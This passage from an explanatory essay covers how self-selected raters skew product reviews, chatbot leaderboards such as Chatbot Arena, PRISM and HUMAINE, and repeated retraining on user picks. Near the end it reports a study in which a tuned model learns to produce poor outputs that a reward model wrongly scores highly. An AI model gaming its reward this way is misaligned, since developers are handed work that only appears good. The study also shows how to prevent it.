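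Anyone who builds a reward model from volunteers' ratings could make the same mistake. The standard check is to hold back some of the ratings and see how well the model predicts them. But the held-back ratings come from the same volunteers and reflect the same choices about what to rate, so a good result is little evidence of how well the model predicts everyone else's preferences.

### Love it or hate it

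Customer reviews show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Over 70% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. A chart of the scores is roughly J-shaped, with some reviews at one star, few in the middle and many at five. Even products averaging three stars had mostly high and low scores, so that average rarely meant customers agreed the product was mediocre.

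Hu and colleagues offer two explanations based on self-selection, besides the simplest one, that people really do love or hate most products. People usually buy things they expect to like, so those who would have disliked a product seldom review it. Among buyers, those with strong feelings are more likely to write a review.

Posted reviews can't settle the question because they leave out everyone who stayed silent. Karaman (2020) notes that research on extreme ratings has commonly relied on public ratings alone. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment in which every participant had to review the same music CD. The scores had a single peak in the middle, and only 3% of participants gave the CD five stars. The average was significantly lower than on Amazon, where ratings of the same CD had the usual J-shaped distribution.

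One CD is a small sample, and people who review an album because a researcher asked them to may give it less attention than people who bought it. But the experiment shows that a J-shaped chart can appear for a product that leaves most people fairly indifferent.

Schoenmueller and colleagues (2020) looked well beyond a single CD in *The polarity of online reviews*, gathering more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most platforms had mainly extreme scores. The share of extreme scores varied with how selective customers were about what they reviewed, as one would expect if selection were a major cause. In experiments and surveys, the researchers also confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review. Extreme scores made the reviews less informative, and Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* reports the researchers' advice to give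 more weight to the number of reviews than to the scores.

Buying and reviewing distort the average rating in different ways. If only people who expect to like a product buy it, the average goes up. If people who love or hate the product are more likely to write reviews, their effects on the average may cancel out, unless one side feels more strongly than the other.

Suppose 1,000 people see an image generator's new style, and 300 love it while 700 mildly dislike it. One in ten of those who love it rates it, and so does one in a hundred of the rest. The developer receives 30 thumbs up and 7 thumbs down, which is 81% approval, even though 70% of the users dislike the style.

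Voluntary ratings carry some information about how much people care, which a poll that required one vote from everyone would miss. The 300 care a lot and the 700 hardly care, so perhaps the style does more good than harm. But clicks also depend on free time, habit and, at Midjourney, the chance of a prize, so a developer who wants to know how much people care would do better to ask them.

*Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) found that hotel guests were more inclined to post extreme and negative ratings, but less so if they were used to posting, probably because rating takes effort and practice reduces it. Frequent raters may therefore give a fairer account of their own opinions than occasional ones, even though they are less typical as people. If effort is what keeps people with moderate opinions from rating, a quick question put to everyone should also bring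 in more of them. A prize for the 2,000 people who rate most seems less likely to, because a user with no strong feelings about the images has little reason to compete for it.

Even customers who post reviews may not say what they think. *The Platform Matters* compared hotel guests' private survey answers with their public reviews and found that unhappy guests gave more positive ratings on TripAdvisor than in the survey. This violates the one condition of Meng's formula and adds error that would remain even if every guest posted a review.

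### Fans arrive first

The mix of raters also changes over time. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, suspected that a new book's first reviewers are often fans of its author. Later readers have less goodwill, so the book's average rating should fall. If early and late buyers had the same tastes, the average should show no trend.

The researchers followed 2,203 hardbacks on Amazon, with about 135,000 reviews in total. The average rating fell over time for 71% of the books, rose for 18% and showed no clear trend for 11%. A curve fitted to all the books together starts at about 4.3 stars and settles at about 3.9, with half of the drop in the first four or five weeks. Because each point on the curve is an average of all the reviews so far, the ratings in new reviews must have fallen further than the curve does.

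Li and Hitt got almost the same result when they left out the first five reviews of each book, so early reviews from publishers and friends of the author probably don't explain the decline. They also found that ratings were more likely to fall for authors who had already published more books. This fits their explanation well, because these authors have had more time to collect fans.

For 427 of the books, the average dropped below its long-term level before recovering. On average, the dip came between the sixth and nineteenth weeks and was about 0.16 stars deep. Li and Hitt think the fans' praise led other people to buy books that didn't suit them, and that these buyers then left poor reviews. If so, some of the later ratings were low because the early ones were high, and the full decline doesn't accurately measure how much fans differ from other readers.

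Early enthusiasts may rate a product too harshly or too generously. Li and Hitt suggest that keen players of computer games tolerate bugs in a new release, while early users of some business software may be especially sensitive to defects. Ratings of that software would start too low and then rise. A developer who tunes a model on the first weeks of feedback should expect unusual raters, but can't assume they will be too generous.

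### Which way enthusiasts lean

Beer enthusiasts have left an unusually detailed record of their taste. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, studied 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. Nearly three million came from RateBeer, a website where people score beers and write notes on them.

McAuley and Leskovec wanted to know how people's ratings change with experience. They built a model with five experience levels, calling reviewers at the top level experts and those at the bottom beginners. Each level had its own set of predictions, and they placed every review at the level whose predictions fitted it best, rather than defining experience by the number of reviews. A person could stay at one level or move up, but never down. Some people started near the top, and others never got there. Only people with at least 50 ratings got levels of their own, so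 even most of the "beginners" were not casual drinkers.

Experts rated almost all strong ales higher than beginners did, and almost all lagers lower. For some beers the gap reached half a star. Strong ales tend to contain a lot of hops, which make them bitter, and McAuley and Leskovec describe hops as a classic acquired taste. The best-rated beers on the site were generally the hoppiest.

But experts and beginners almost always agreed on whether a beer was above or below average. Both groups disliked Bud Light, a mass-market lager, and liked Firestone XV, a popular beer, but the experts' ratings were more extreme in each case. Across all their reviews, the two groups had similar averages and a similar spread, so the experts were not simply using more of the scale.

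If enthusiasts for AI images are like this, their ratings would usually favor the style other users prefer, but overstate how much they prefer it. That could still do harm because RLHF magnifies such gaps, and users who like some ornament could get far more than they wanted.

The real gap is probably wider than it appears in the beer data, because people who join a beer-rating website are already keen on beer, as McAuley and Leskovec acknowledge. Bud Light was then the best-selling beer in the United States, yet even the site's beginners disliked it. Price and advertising explain some of those sales, but a large part of the beer-drinking public presumably doesn't mind the taste. The disagreement between the site's users and people who never visit it would matter most to a brewer, and no comparison within the site can measure it.

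The other reason is that experts have more influence on a beer's average score. On most of the sites, more reviews came from users at the top level of experience than from those at any other level. A high average therefore partly means that experts liked the beer, so it is less surprising that experts preferred beers with high averages.

The pattern also varies by product. It was strongest for RateBeer and for films on Amazon, weaker for food and for BeerAdvocate, another beer website, and absent from CellarTracker, a wine website. McAuley and Leskovec warn against concluding that films need more expertise than wine, since the film reviewers may have been a more mixed group. Still, enthusiasts do not always favour what is already highly rated.

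### Better judges, or different ones?

Experienced raters may deserve more influence if their experience makes them better judges. Someone who has tried 500 beers has far more to compare a new one with than someone who has tried five, and can probably tell deliberate sourness from a brewing fault. On this view, a beginner's low score for a bitter ale is a kind of mistake that the beginner would correct after trying more of them.

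Experts agreed with each other about the same products more than beginners did, and the model predicted their ratings more accurately. On RateBeer, its average squared error was 0.30 for experts and 0.49 for beginners. McAuley and Leskovec say one would expect agreement and predictability from real experts, but they decline to call experienced reviewers better or more accurate. They claim only that people with similar experience rate in similar ways.

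Researchers are right to be careful about treating agreement among raters as a sign of expertise, because a group can agree for other reasons. People who spend years on the same website read each other's reviews and learn what its members admire. They would then agree more and become easier to predict, whether or not they had become better at tasting beer. Experts in one tradition may also agree perfectly with each other and still differ from experts in another.

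The case for the experts' taste would be more persuasive if beginners came to share it as they gained experience. Many reviewers do seem to move that way, but less reliably than the data suggest. The model does not allow anyone to move back down, so it would miss someone who tried strong ales for a year and then happily returned to lager. People who gained experience slowly were also more likely to stop reviewing, some perhaps because they never came to like what the site's members liked. If so, experience would seem to have changed the remaining reviewers' minds, when the people who disagreed had left.

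Even a real change of taste would not make the new taste right for everybody. McAuley and Leskovec give the example of *Seven Samurai*, a film that someone who enjoys action films may not appreciate until she has seen many more. They want a recommender to suggest what people will enjoy now, while recognising that their tastes may develop. It should suggest lager to a beginner who prefers it now, even if that person would love bitter ale in five years. Similarly, an AI model whose target population is mostly casual users should suit their current tastes, as many of them will never become enthusiasts.

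Expertise is easier to establish when raters' judgements can be checked. If experienced users of an image generator notice malformed hands that others miss, a developer can count the fingers, and most people would welcome the correction. If experienced chatbot users spot more factual errors, someone can look up the facts. A score of 4.5 for a bitter ale cannot be checked in this way, because it mixes the reviewer's judgement of how well the brewer made the beer with the reviewer's liking for bitterness.

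A direct test would be to ask enthusiasts which picture they prefer and which one they think most users would choose. The developer could compare the second answer with the choices of a random sample of users. Enthusiasts who predicted those choices well would be useful judges even if their own taste was unusual, and the developer could train its model on their predictions. We can't judge from the ratings of beers, books and songs how well enthusiasts would make these predictions, because the websites only asked people what they liked.

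## Whether the choice of raters changes which chatbot wins

Researchers have recruited people to compare chatbots, ranked the models separately for each group of raters, and tuned models on one group's ratings at a time. These studies are more direct tests of whether self-selected raters would pick a different chatbot from everyone else, which the records of beer, books and songs can't show. The results need careful reading because a leaderboard can be unrepresentative even if its voters have ordinary tastes. The voters may ask unusual questions, or companies may enter versions of their models chosen to please them.

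### Who rates the chatbots

OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers wrote and ranked an assistant's replies, surveyed its contributors. About 89% of respondents were men, and their median age was 26. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, who ran the project, also reported that a small group of very active users did much of the work. The survey was optional, so the true proportions may have differed, but they are very unlikely to have been close to those of the general public.

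Researchers know less about Chatbot Arena's voters, because the site's public voting record doesn't include their age, sex or occupation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the record from May 2023 to August 2024, with nearly 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. Each identifier averaged fewer than four votes, but the most active 1% cast 22% of the votes in the main sample. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a whole school could count as one voter, and someone with a phone and a laptop could count as two.

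The voters' questions give some idea of who they are. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, say that the site's users lean towards software developers. They point to a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions are about Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. (Chaucer might not do much better with the general public, of course.)

Arena has grown a great deal since then, which may have made its voters less unusual. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, so the company presumably cares what model developers think of it.

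The French government runs a similar site for the general public, with plain explanations and no accounts or prizes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and that about 89% of its data was in French. Schools and universities use it widely, and a national digital skills programme has added it to its AI lessons. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in those lessons in 2026.

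Termignon and colleagues say that their users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruiting through schools and similar institutions reinforces this bias. The site collects no demographic information, so the team can't reweight the votes to match the population.

They also suspect that visitors often ask short test questions instead of doing real work, and that they avoid confidential subjects because the site may publish what they write. The site's publicity may encourage too many questions about French culture. Some people may vote without reading both answers, or favour the one that is longer, sounds more confident, has more emojis or appears sooner. The voters can still be unrepresentative even though the public body running the site has removed nearly every obstacle to voting.

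### The same models with different voters

The PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbots' replies, lets researchers compare how different groups rank the same models. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models using about 6,700 conversations, then again using only participants from one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. But the overall winner, Command, never ranked below fifth in any region.

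Chance explains some of this movement. The regional groups were much smaller than the whole sample, and Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants varied considerably.

The PRISM researchers also applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, while open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. This is close to a direct comparison of recruited raters with volunteers, but the conversations differed too much to isolate the effect of the raters. PRISM encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, while Chatbot Arena's visitors asked for more help with programming and other tasks. PRISM also instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

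Kirk and colleagues then looked at what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from a representative sample of Americans and identified the model each group rated highest on average. They measured how much the whole sample, and particular parts of it, liked that model.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population less well. A group of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. More surprisingly, a group of 100 White people tended to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100, but worse for people who were not White. This may be because most of the population was White, so a group drawn only from the majority gave a less noisy estimate of the average. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would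 approve of that group and miss the harm to the minority.

No model would have suited everybody, whichever raters were chosen. Participants usually saw replies from four models at the start of a conversation, so picking at random would have made each model the favourite about 25% of the time. Even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared.

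### Age matters more than politics

Prolific, through which PRISM recruited its participants, has since run a much larger study called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. They collected votes in 22 overlapping groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, at least three times. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower measures, such as reasoning and communication style.

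All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits from a finding that volunteers are a poor substitute for a carefully recruited sample. But they published their data, so others can check the result.

One participant can be young, Hispanic and a Democrat, so the researchers needed a way to separate the effects. They extended the Bradley–Terry model, giving model A this advantage over model B:

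advantage = (θ(A) − θ(B)) + (u(A) − u(B)) / √3

θ (theta) is a model's general score. For a given rater, u is the sum of three adjustments to that score, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one alone. With the adjustments in hand, the researchers could work out a ranking for each group, or weight the groups by their share of the census to get one for the population.

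Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better among older raters, had about a 96% probability of being the overall winner. If only young Americans had voted, a different model would have won. Too many Democrats among the raters would probably have left the ranking close to the census-weighted one.

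On some questions, participants preferred one model too rarely for the choice of raters to matter much. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time. Ordinary conversations may not often give people a reason to notice a difference.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that groups of voters within Arena's data also differed substantially in which of two models they preferred.

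None of these comparisons is between enthusiasts and other users. Age may be a rough guide to enthusiasm, since OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly young, but plenty of young people have no interest in testing chatbots. PRISM's participants reported how often they used language models, and 7% said every day. A researcher could use their answers to compare heavy users with the rest, which would test the question much better than another comparison by region.

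### How small a difference can change the ranking

Many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were too close to tell apart, and a slight difference in taste can move such a model several places. A shift of 2.8 places in a field of 28 therefore may not reflect a large difference in taste.

The scores at the top of Arena's leaderboard are also close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall for 16–22 November 2026, with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, with 1,503. On this kind of scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 24-point lead means Gemini would win about 53% of the contests between them that had a winner.

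Suppose people who never vote on Arena preferred Claude by the same margin, so that Gemini won only 47% of the time with them. The two models would then tie in a target population split equally between voters and non-voters. A difference in taste of about seven percentage points between the groups would therefore erase a six-place lead. Groups of raters in HUMAINE and PRISM differed enough to move models by several places, so it would be rash to assume that Arena's order holds for everyone. But when two models are this close, a user who picks the less suitable one doesn't lose much.

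Even without any bias, removing a few votes can change which chatbot ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes this on Chatbot Arena and several similar sites.

### Early and late voters

Chatbot Arena's voting records can also be used to compare people who began voting early with those who came later. Chen and colleagues examined about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same, so any change in the results had to come from the voters, their questions or the website. Voters can choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. Votes that both were bad made up 17% of the total, and for any given pair of models their share rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

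A change in who was voting could have caused this, much as a book's average rating falls when people other than the author's fans start rating it. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But voters who stayed for at least a month also became harsher, by 1.9 points a month, which suggests that better chatbots were raising people's standards. The trend hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions.

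Voters' choice of winner was much steadier. When they picked one of two unequal models, they chose the stronger about two-thirds of the time. This share fell in 2023, when far fewer people were voting, but showed no trend during 2024. So although the meaning of a "both are bad" vote had shifted somewhat by 2024, a preference for one answer over another probably still meant what it had a year earlier.

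The same models kept winning after many new voters joined, which is encouraging for leaderboards. This is weaker evidence about what the public would prefer, because the new voters had also chosen to visit a website for comparing chatbots.

### Models tuned on one group's ratings

A different ranking matters less if models tuned on different people's ratings turn out alike. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the questions were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering.

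Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then tuned separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, using direct preference optimization. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was also about 5 points. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. Tuning on a group's ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

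These effects are real but modest, and they would probably be smaller for everyday requests, because men and women have more reason to disagree about an offensive remark on gender than about a recipe. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44.

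How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with an untuned model, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 16. This 8-point gap is more than twice the gap between the men's and women's models. A developer who recruits a balanced group of raters but keeps only the majority's opinion could lose much of the benefit.

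The scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would, it would give higher marks to a model tuned on liberals' ratings. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changed the models, but not which group's model was better. It would be more informative to have each group rate both groups' models.

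### What the voters ask

Voters with ordinary tastes can still produce a misleading ranking if they ask about unusual things. In PRISM, Zephyr ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. Command ranked first in every kind of conversation.

What raters ask depends partly on who they are. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and women talked more about gender than men did. But the connection was fairly loose, and people from very different backgrounds often asked almost the same thing. Even then, they disagreed about the answers, so their choice of subjects cannot explain all the differences between them.

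The subjects vary between sites. When Petrova and colleagues let people choose what to discuss, the most common subject was health, with 13% of conversations, followed by sport. On compar:IA, science, technology and education account for almost a third of requests, as one would expect from a site that many people use at school. On Chatbot Arena, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to nearly 16% in December 2024, which would help a model that writes good Russian even if no voter's taste had changed.

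Developers can learn what Arena's visitors ask and train their models for it. Singh and colleagues found that 7% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Companies that run their own models receive every request sent to those models, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data. They tested each version on 500 difficult requests from Arena, using GPT-4o to choose between its answer and a small Llama model's. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of these contests, compared with 42.7% for the 30% version and 49.9% for the 70% version. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 30% and 70% versions scored slightly lower (64.4% and 65.9%) than the version without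 Arena data (66.5%).

Arena replied that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge can't show how Arena's human voters would rate a model. That is fair, and the size of the gain on the real leaderboard remains unknown. But the experiment shows that a model can get much better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask without improving on a more general test.

### Entries chosen to please the voters

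In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, people who tried Maverick didn't think it was better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a special version "optimized for conversationality".

The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the version that the public could download, and promised to update their rules.

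Singh and colleagues found that companies were also testing many versions in private. They identified 27 versions from Meta leading up to Llama 4's release and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A company could then choose to publish only its best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

The version with the highest score may be ahead partly by luck. If ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes will correct this error. But one version may also suit Arena's voters better than the others do, and it will keep that advantage if the new votes come from the same kind of voters.

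Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, as Arena pointed out, so the difference could easily have been chance. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If that gap is accurate, the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of contests between the two.

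The size of the advantage is in dispute. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that private testing could raise a company's best score by 50 points or more. Arena objected that this number depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. Arena's estimate seems more useful for judging the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how much a company can gain by finding the version that Arena's voters like best.

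Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did not accept a limit and said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It did agree that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

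Arena's rules, updated in April (Arena, 2026), require a developer that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena will remove the model from the leaderboard if the public version differs, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's release.

These rules deal sensibly with lucky scores and special versions, but they still allow a company to release whichever version Arena's voters preferred. LMArena has argued that it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people. That is true if the model is meant for those people, but a company that mostly serves hospitals or schools could use the same test and choose the wrong version.

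### Adjusting for length and formatting

Developers can also appeal to voters by making answers longer and adding headings, lists and bold text. Arena's researchers responded by adding these features to the ranking formula. In simplified form, with length as the only feature, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

log odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

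As before, r is each model's score. The new term, γ (gamma), measures how much extra length helps an answer. The fitting procedure estimates both γ and the scores from the votes. A model that wins mainly because its answers are long will have a lower score than under the original formula.

The adjustment changed the ranking. But according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of formatting and length on compar:IA, it did not establish whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. A long answer may be padded, or it may cover something the other answer missed.

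Developers worried about self-selected voters need to know whether other people like long answers too, because if they do, removing the effect of length makes the ranking less representative of what people want. PRISM suggests they might. Its recruited participants also gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with numbered lists, although every model was instructed to stay within 50 words.

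## How repeated selection pushes a model toward an extreme

If each new model is trained on people's picks among the previous model's outputs, any bias in those picks counts again in every round, and each round starts from a model that earlier picks have already changed. When people vote once between finished chatbots, any bias in their votes counts only once.

### Why popular outputs keep gaining

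Ferbach and colleagues give an exact formula for curation in which users pick one of K outputs and the next model trains only on the picks. If the current model produces an output x with probability p(x), the next one produces it with this probability:

p′(x) = p(x) × average of { K × exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₂)) + … + exp(r(x_K))] }

Here r is the reward, and x₂ to x_K are the outputs that appear beside x. The average covers all the other outputs the model might have produced alongside x. The fraction is the chance that people pick x. If that chance is 1/K, multiplying by K gives 1, and x stays as common as it was. Outputs that people pick more often than that become more common, and those they pick less often become less common.

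The rivals come from the same model, so popular outputs increasingly compete with each other as they become common. This slows their gains but doesn't reverse them. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in every round the average of exp(r) rises by at least:

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r))

The variance measures how much the model's outputs differ in reward. When they differ a lot, users have a real choice and the average reward rises quickly. But the average can never exceed the highest reward, so the total gain is limited. The variance must therefore fall to zero, with the model eventually producing only outputs with the highest reward.

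The same formula relates repeated selection to RLHF. When K is large, chance differences between sets of rivals average out, and each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r(x)), before rescaling. After t rounds, the probability has been multiplied by exp(t × r(x)). RLHF multiplies it by exp(r(x)/β), which is the same factor when β = 1/t.

Ten rounds of picking from many options change a model as much as RLHF with β set to 0.1. Each time a developer retrains on users' picks, the effective β falls, although the developer never chooses its value as they would in RLHF.

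### Ten rounds with the 1,000 users

In the earlier example, ornate images won 61% of the ratings, although only 44% of the image generator's 1,000 users prefer them. Suppose the site now shows two images at a time, the next model trains on the users' picks, and the enthusiasts keep making the same share of those picks.

The model starts by drawing ornate and plain images equally often. In a quarter of the pairs, both images are ornate, so the user must pick an ornate one. Half of the pairs are mixed, and users pick the ornate image in 61% of those. In the remaining quarter, both images are plain. Ornate images therefore make up 25% + 0.61 × 50%, or about 56%, of the picks, and the next model draws them that often.

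For any ornate share p, the same reasoning gives:

p′ = p² + 0.6105 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.221p(1 − p)

The win rate is 1,160 out of 1,900, or 0.6105, and 0.221 is twice that minus one. The table shows the ornate share in this case and two others. In one, every user makes the same number of picks, so ornate wins 44% of mixed pairs and p falls by 0.12p(1 − p) each round. In the other, the enthusiasts still pick more often, but half of the training images are reference data, split evenly between the styles.

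| Rounds of retraining | Enthusiasts pick more often | Everyone picks equally often | Enthusiasts pick more often, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 47% | 53% |
| 2 | 61% | 44% | 54% |
| 5 | 76% | 35% | 55% |
| 10 | 91% | 23% | 55% |

After two rounds, the models trained only on picks draw ornate images about as often as their raters would choose them. Further rounds push the models past that rate toward an extreme. With the enthusiasts' extra picks, ornate images reach 91% of output, although most users prefer plain ones. With perfectly representative picks, they fall to 23% and would eventually disappear, although 44% of users want them. The composition effect determines which style the model comes to favor, and intensification gradually eliminates the other.

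If users chose from many images instead of two, and all had the same slight preference for ornate ones, the odds of an ornate image would multiply by 1.57 each round. The share of ornate images would reach 99% after ten rounds, the same share that RLHF gave with β at 0.1.

The speed depends heavily on the size of the preference. If ornate images won only 51% of mixed pairs, the model would need about 115 rounds to reach 91%, or more than 50 years at two rounds a year. A theorem about the eventual outcome may matter very little to a developer who retrains a few times on a nearly even preference.

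### What reference data can hold back

In the table's last column, each new model learns half from reference data and half from picks:

p′ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × [p + 0.221p(1 − p)]

The ornate share stops changing when p′ equals p, at about 55%. Even a little reference data keeps the share from reaching 100%. If reference data makes up a tenth of the training images, the ornate share settles at about 81%.

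Reference data does not correct the raters' bias, though. Suppose the developer somehow knew that 44% of users prefer ornate images and built the reference data to match. If half of the training images came from this data, the model would still settle at about 50% ornate images, because the other half would keep shifting it towards the enthusiasts' choices.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model that starts out matching its reference data will stay within a fixed distance of it if the reference share is more than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. The threshold is one-half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved that above the same threshold the model also settles into a single final state, wherever it started.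 They leave open what happens below it. In the two-style example, the model settles with any amount of reference data, so the threshold is a limit of the proof and not a known tipping point.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that without reference data, a small change in rewards can completely change the final model. With only two styles, for example, ornate images eventually take over if they win 50.1% of mixed pairs and vanish if they win 49.9%. With enough reference data, a small change in what raters like produces only a small change in the final model, which is a large advantage for a developer who can't measure rewards precisely.

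### People who know what they like

The theorem about rising rewards assumes that everyone has the same rewards, and that people given the same options choose differently only by chance. Zhao and colleagues allow for differences between raters, but they treat a person's unusual liking for one ornate image as unrelated to that person's liking for the next. Real tastes are more consistent, and someone who wants a plain image will probably pick one whenever it appears.

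With two styles and two images at a time, this makes no difference, because the result depends only on how often people pick the ornate image from a mixed pair. With four images, it can change the outcome. Suppose 61% of picks come from people who choose an ornate image whenever one is available, and 39% from people who do the same for plain images. If plain images have fallen to 1% of the output, about 4% of the sets of four still contain one. The people who prefer plain images pick it, so plain images make up about 1.5% of the picks and their share starts to recover. From an even start, the ornate share settles at about 70%.

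When people pick from K images on a screen, a rare style recovers if those who want it make more than 1/K of the picks. With four images, that threshold is a quarter. A style that only 5% of pickers want would need more than 20 images, so small minorities would still lose out.

Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K, the number of options in each choice, as a safeguard because it weakens each round of selection. This holds when people share one taste. When they have firm and different tastes, more options can protect a large minority, because its members can nearly always find something they like. Real users are presumably somewhere in between, with preferences that are fairly stable but not absolute. To predict the outcome, a developer would need to know whether the same people keep choosing the same styles, which total wins and losses don't show.

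### When selection simply improves the model

The final model can still produce varied outputs if many different outputs tie for the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues proved that these tied outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other. For example, if users care only about whether a picture's hands have the right number of fingers, repeated selection removes the pictures with malformed hands and keeps both ornate and plain ones. The mix of the two styles changes only if one gets hands wrong more often than the other.

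Exact ties are probably rare, however. Ferbach and colleagues tested repeated selection with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, their model produced 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500 for training. An image classifier supplied the rewards in place of people. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the model came to produce almost only airplanes, as one would expect.

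Another test rewarded pictures for how confidently the classifier recognised them, whatever they showed. Confidence is a rough stand-in for picture quality and doesn't directly favour any class. The average reward rose, but the ten classes became less and less equal. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so a preference for clear pictures became a preference for certain subjects. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off. This result comes from a very small model, so it may not hold for real image generators.

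In this theory, selection also pushes the model only as far as what the raters like best. If they like moderately ornate pictures best, the model will settle on those rather than on the most elaborate ones it can draw.

A model could still go past what anyone wants if people's choices don't reflect what they like. They may pick the more striking of two pictures, but tire of that style once every picture has it. Mistakes in a reward model could have a similar effect. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied developers who repeatedly retrain the reward model on the tuned model's own outputs. The tuned model learns to produce poor outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and feedback on those outputs then reinforces the mistake. In small tests, including one with a language model of about a billion parameters,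 they prevented this by penalising the tuned model for how its outputs would shift the next reward model.

### When tastes follow the model

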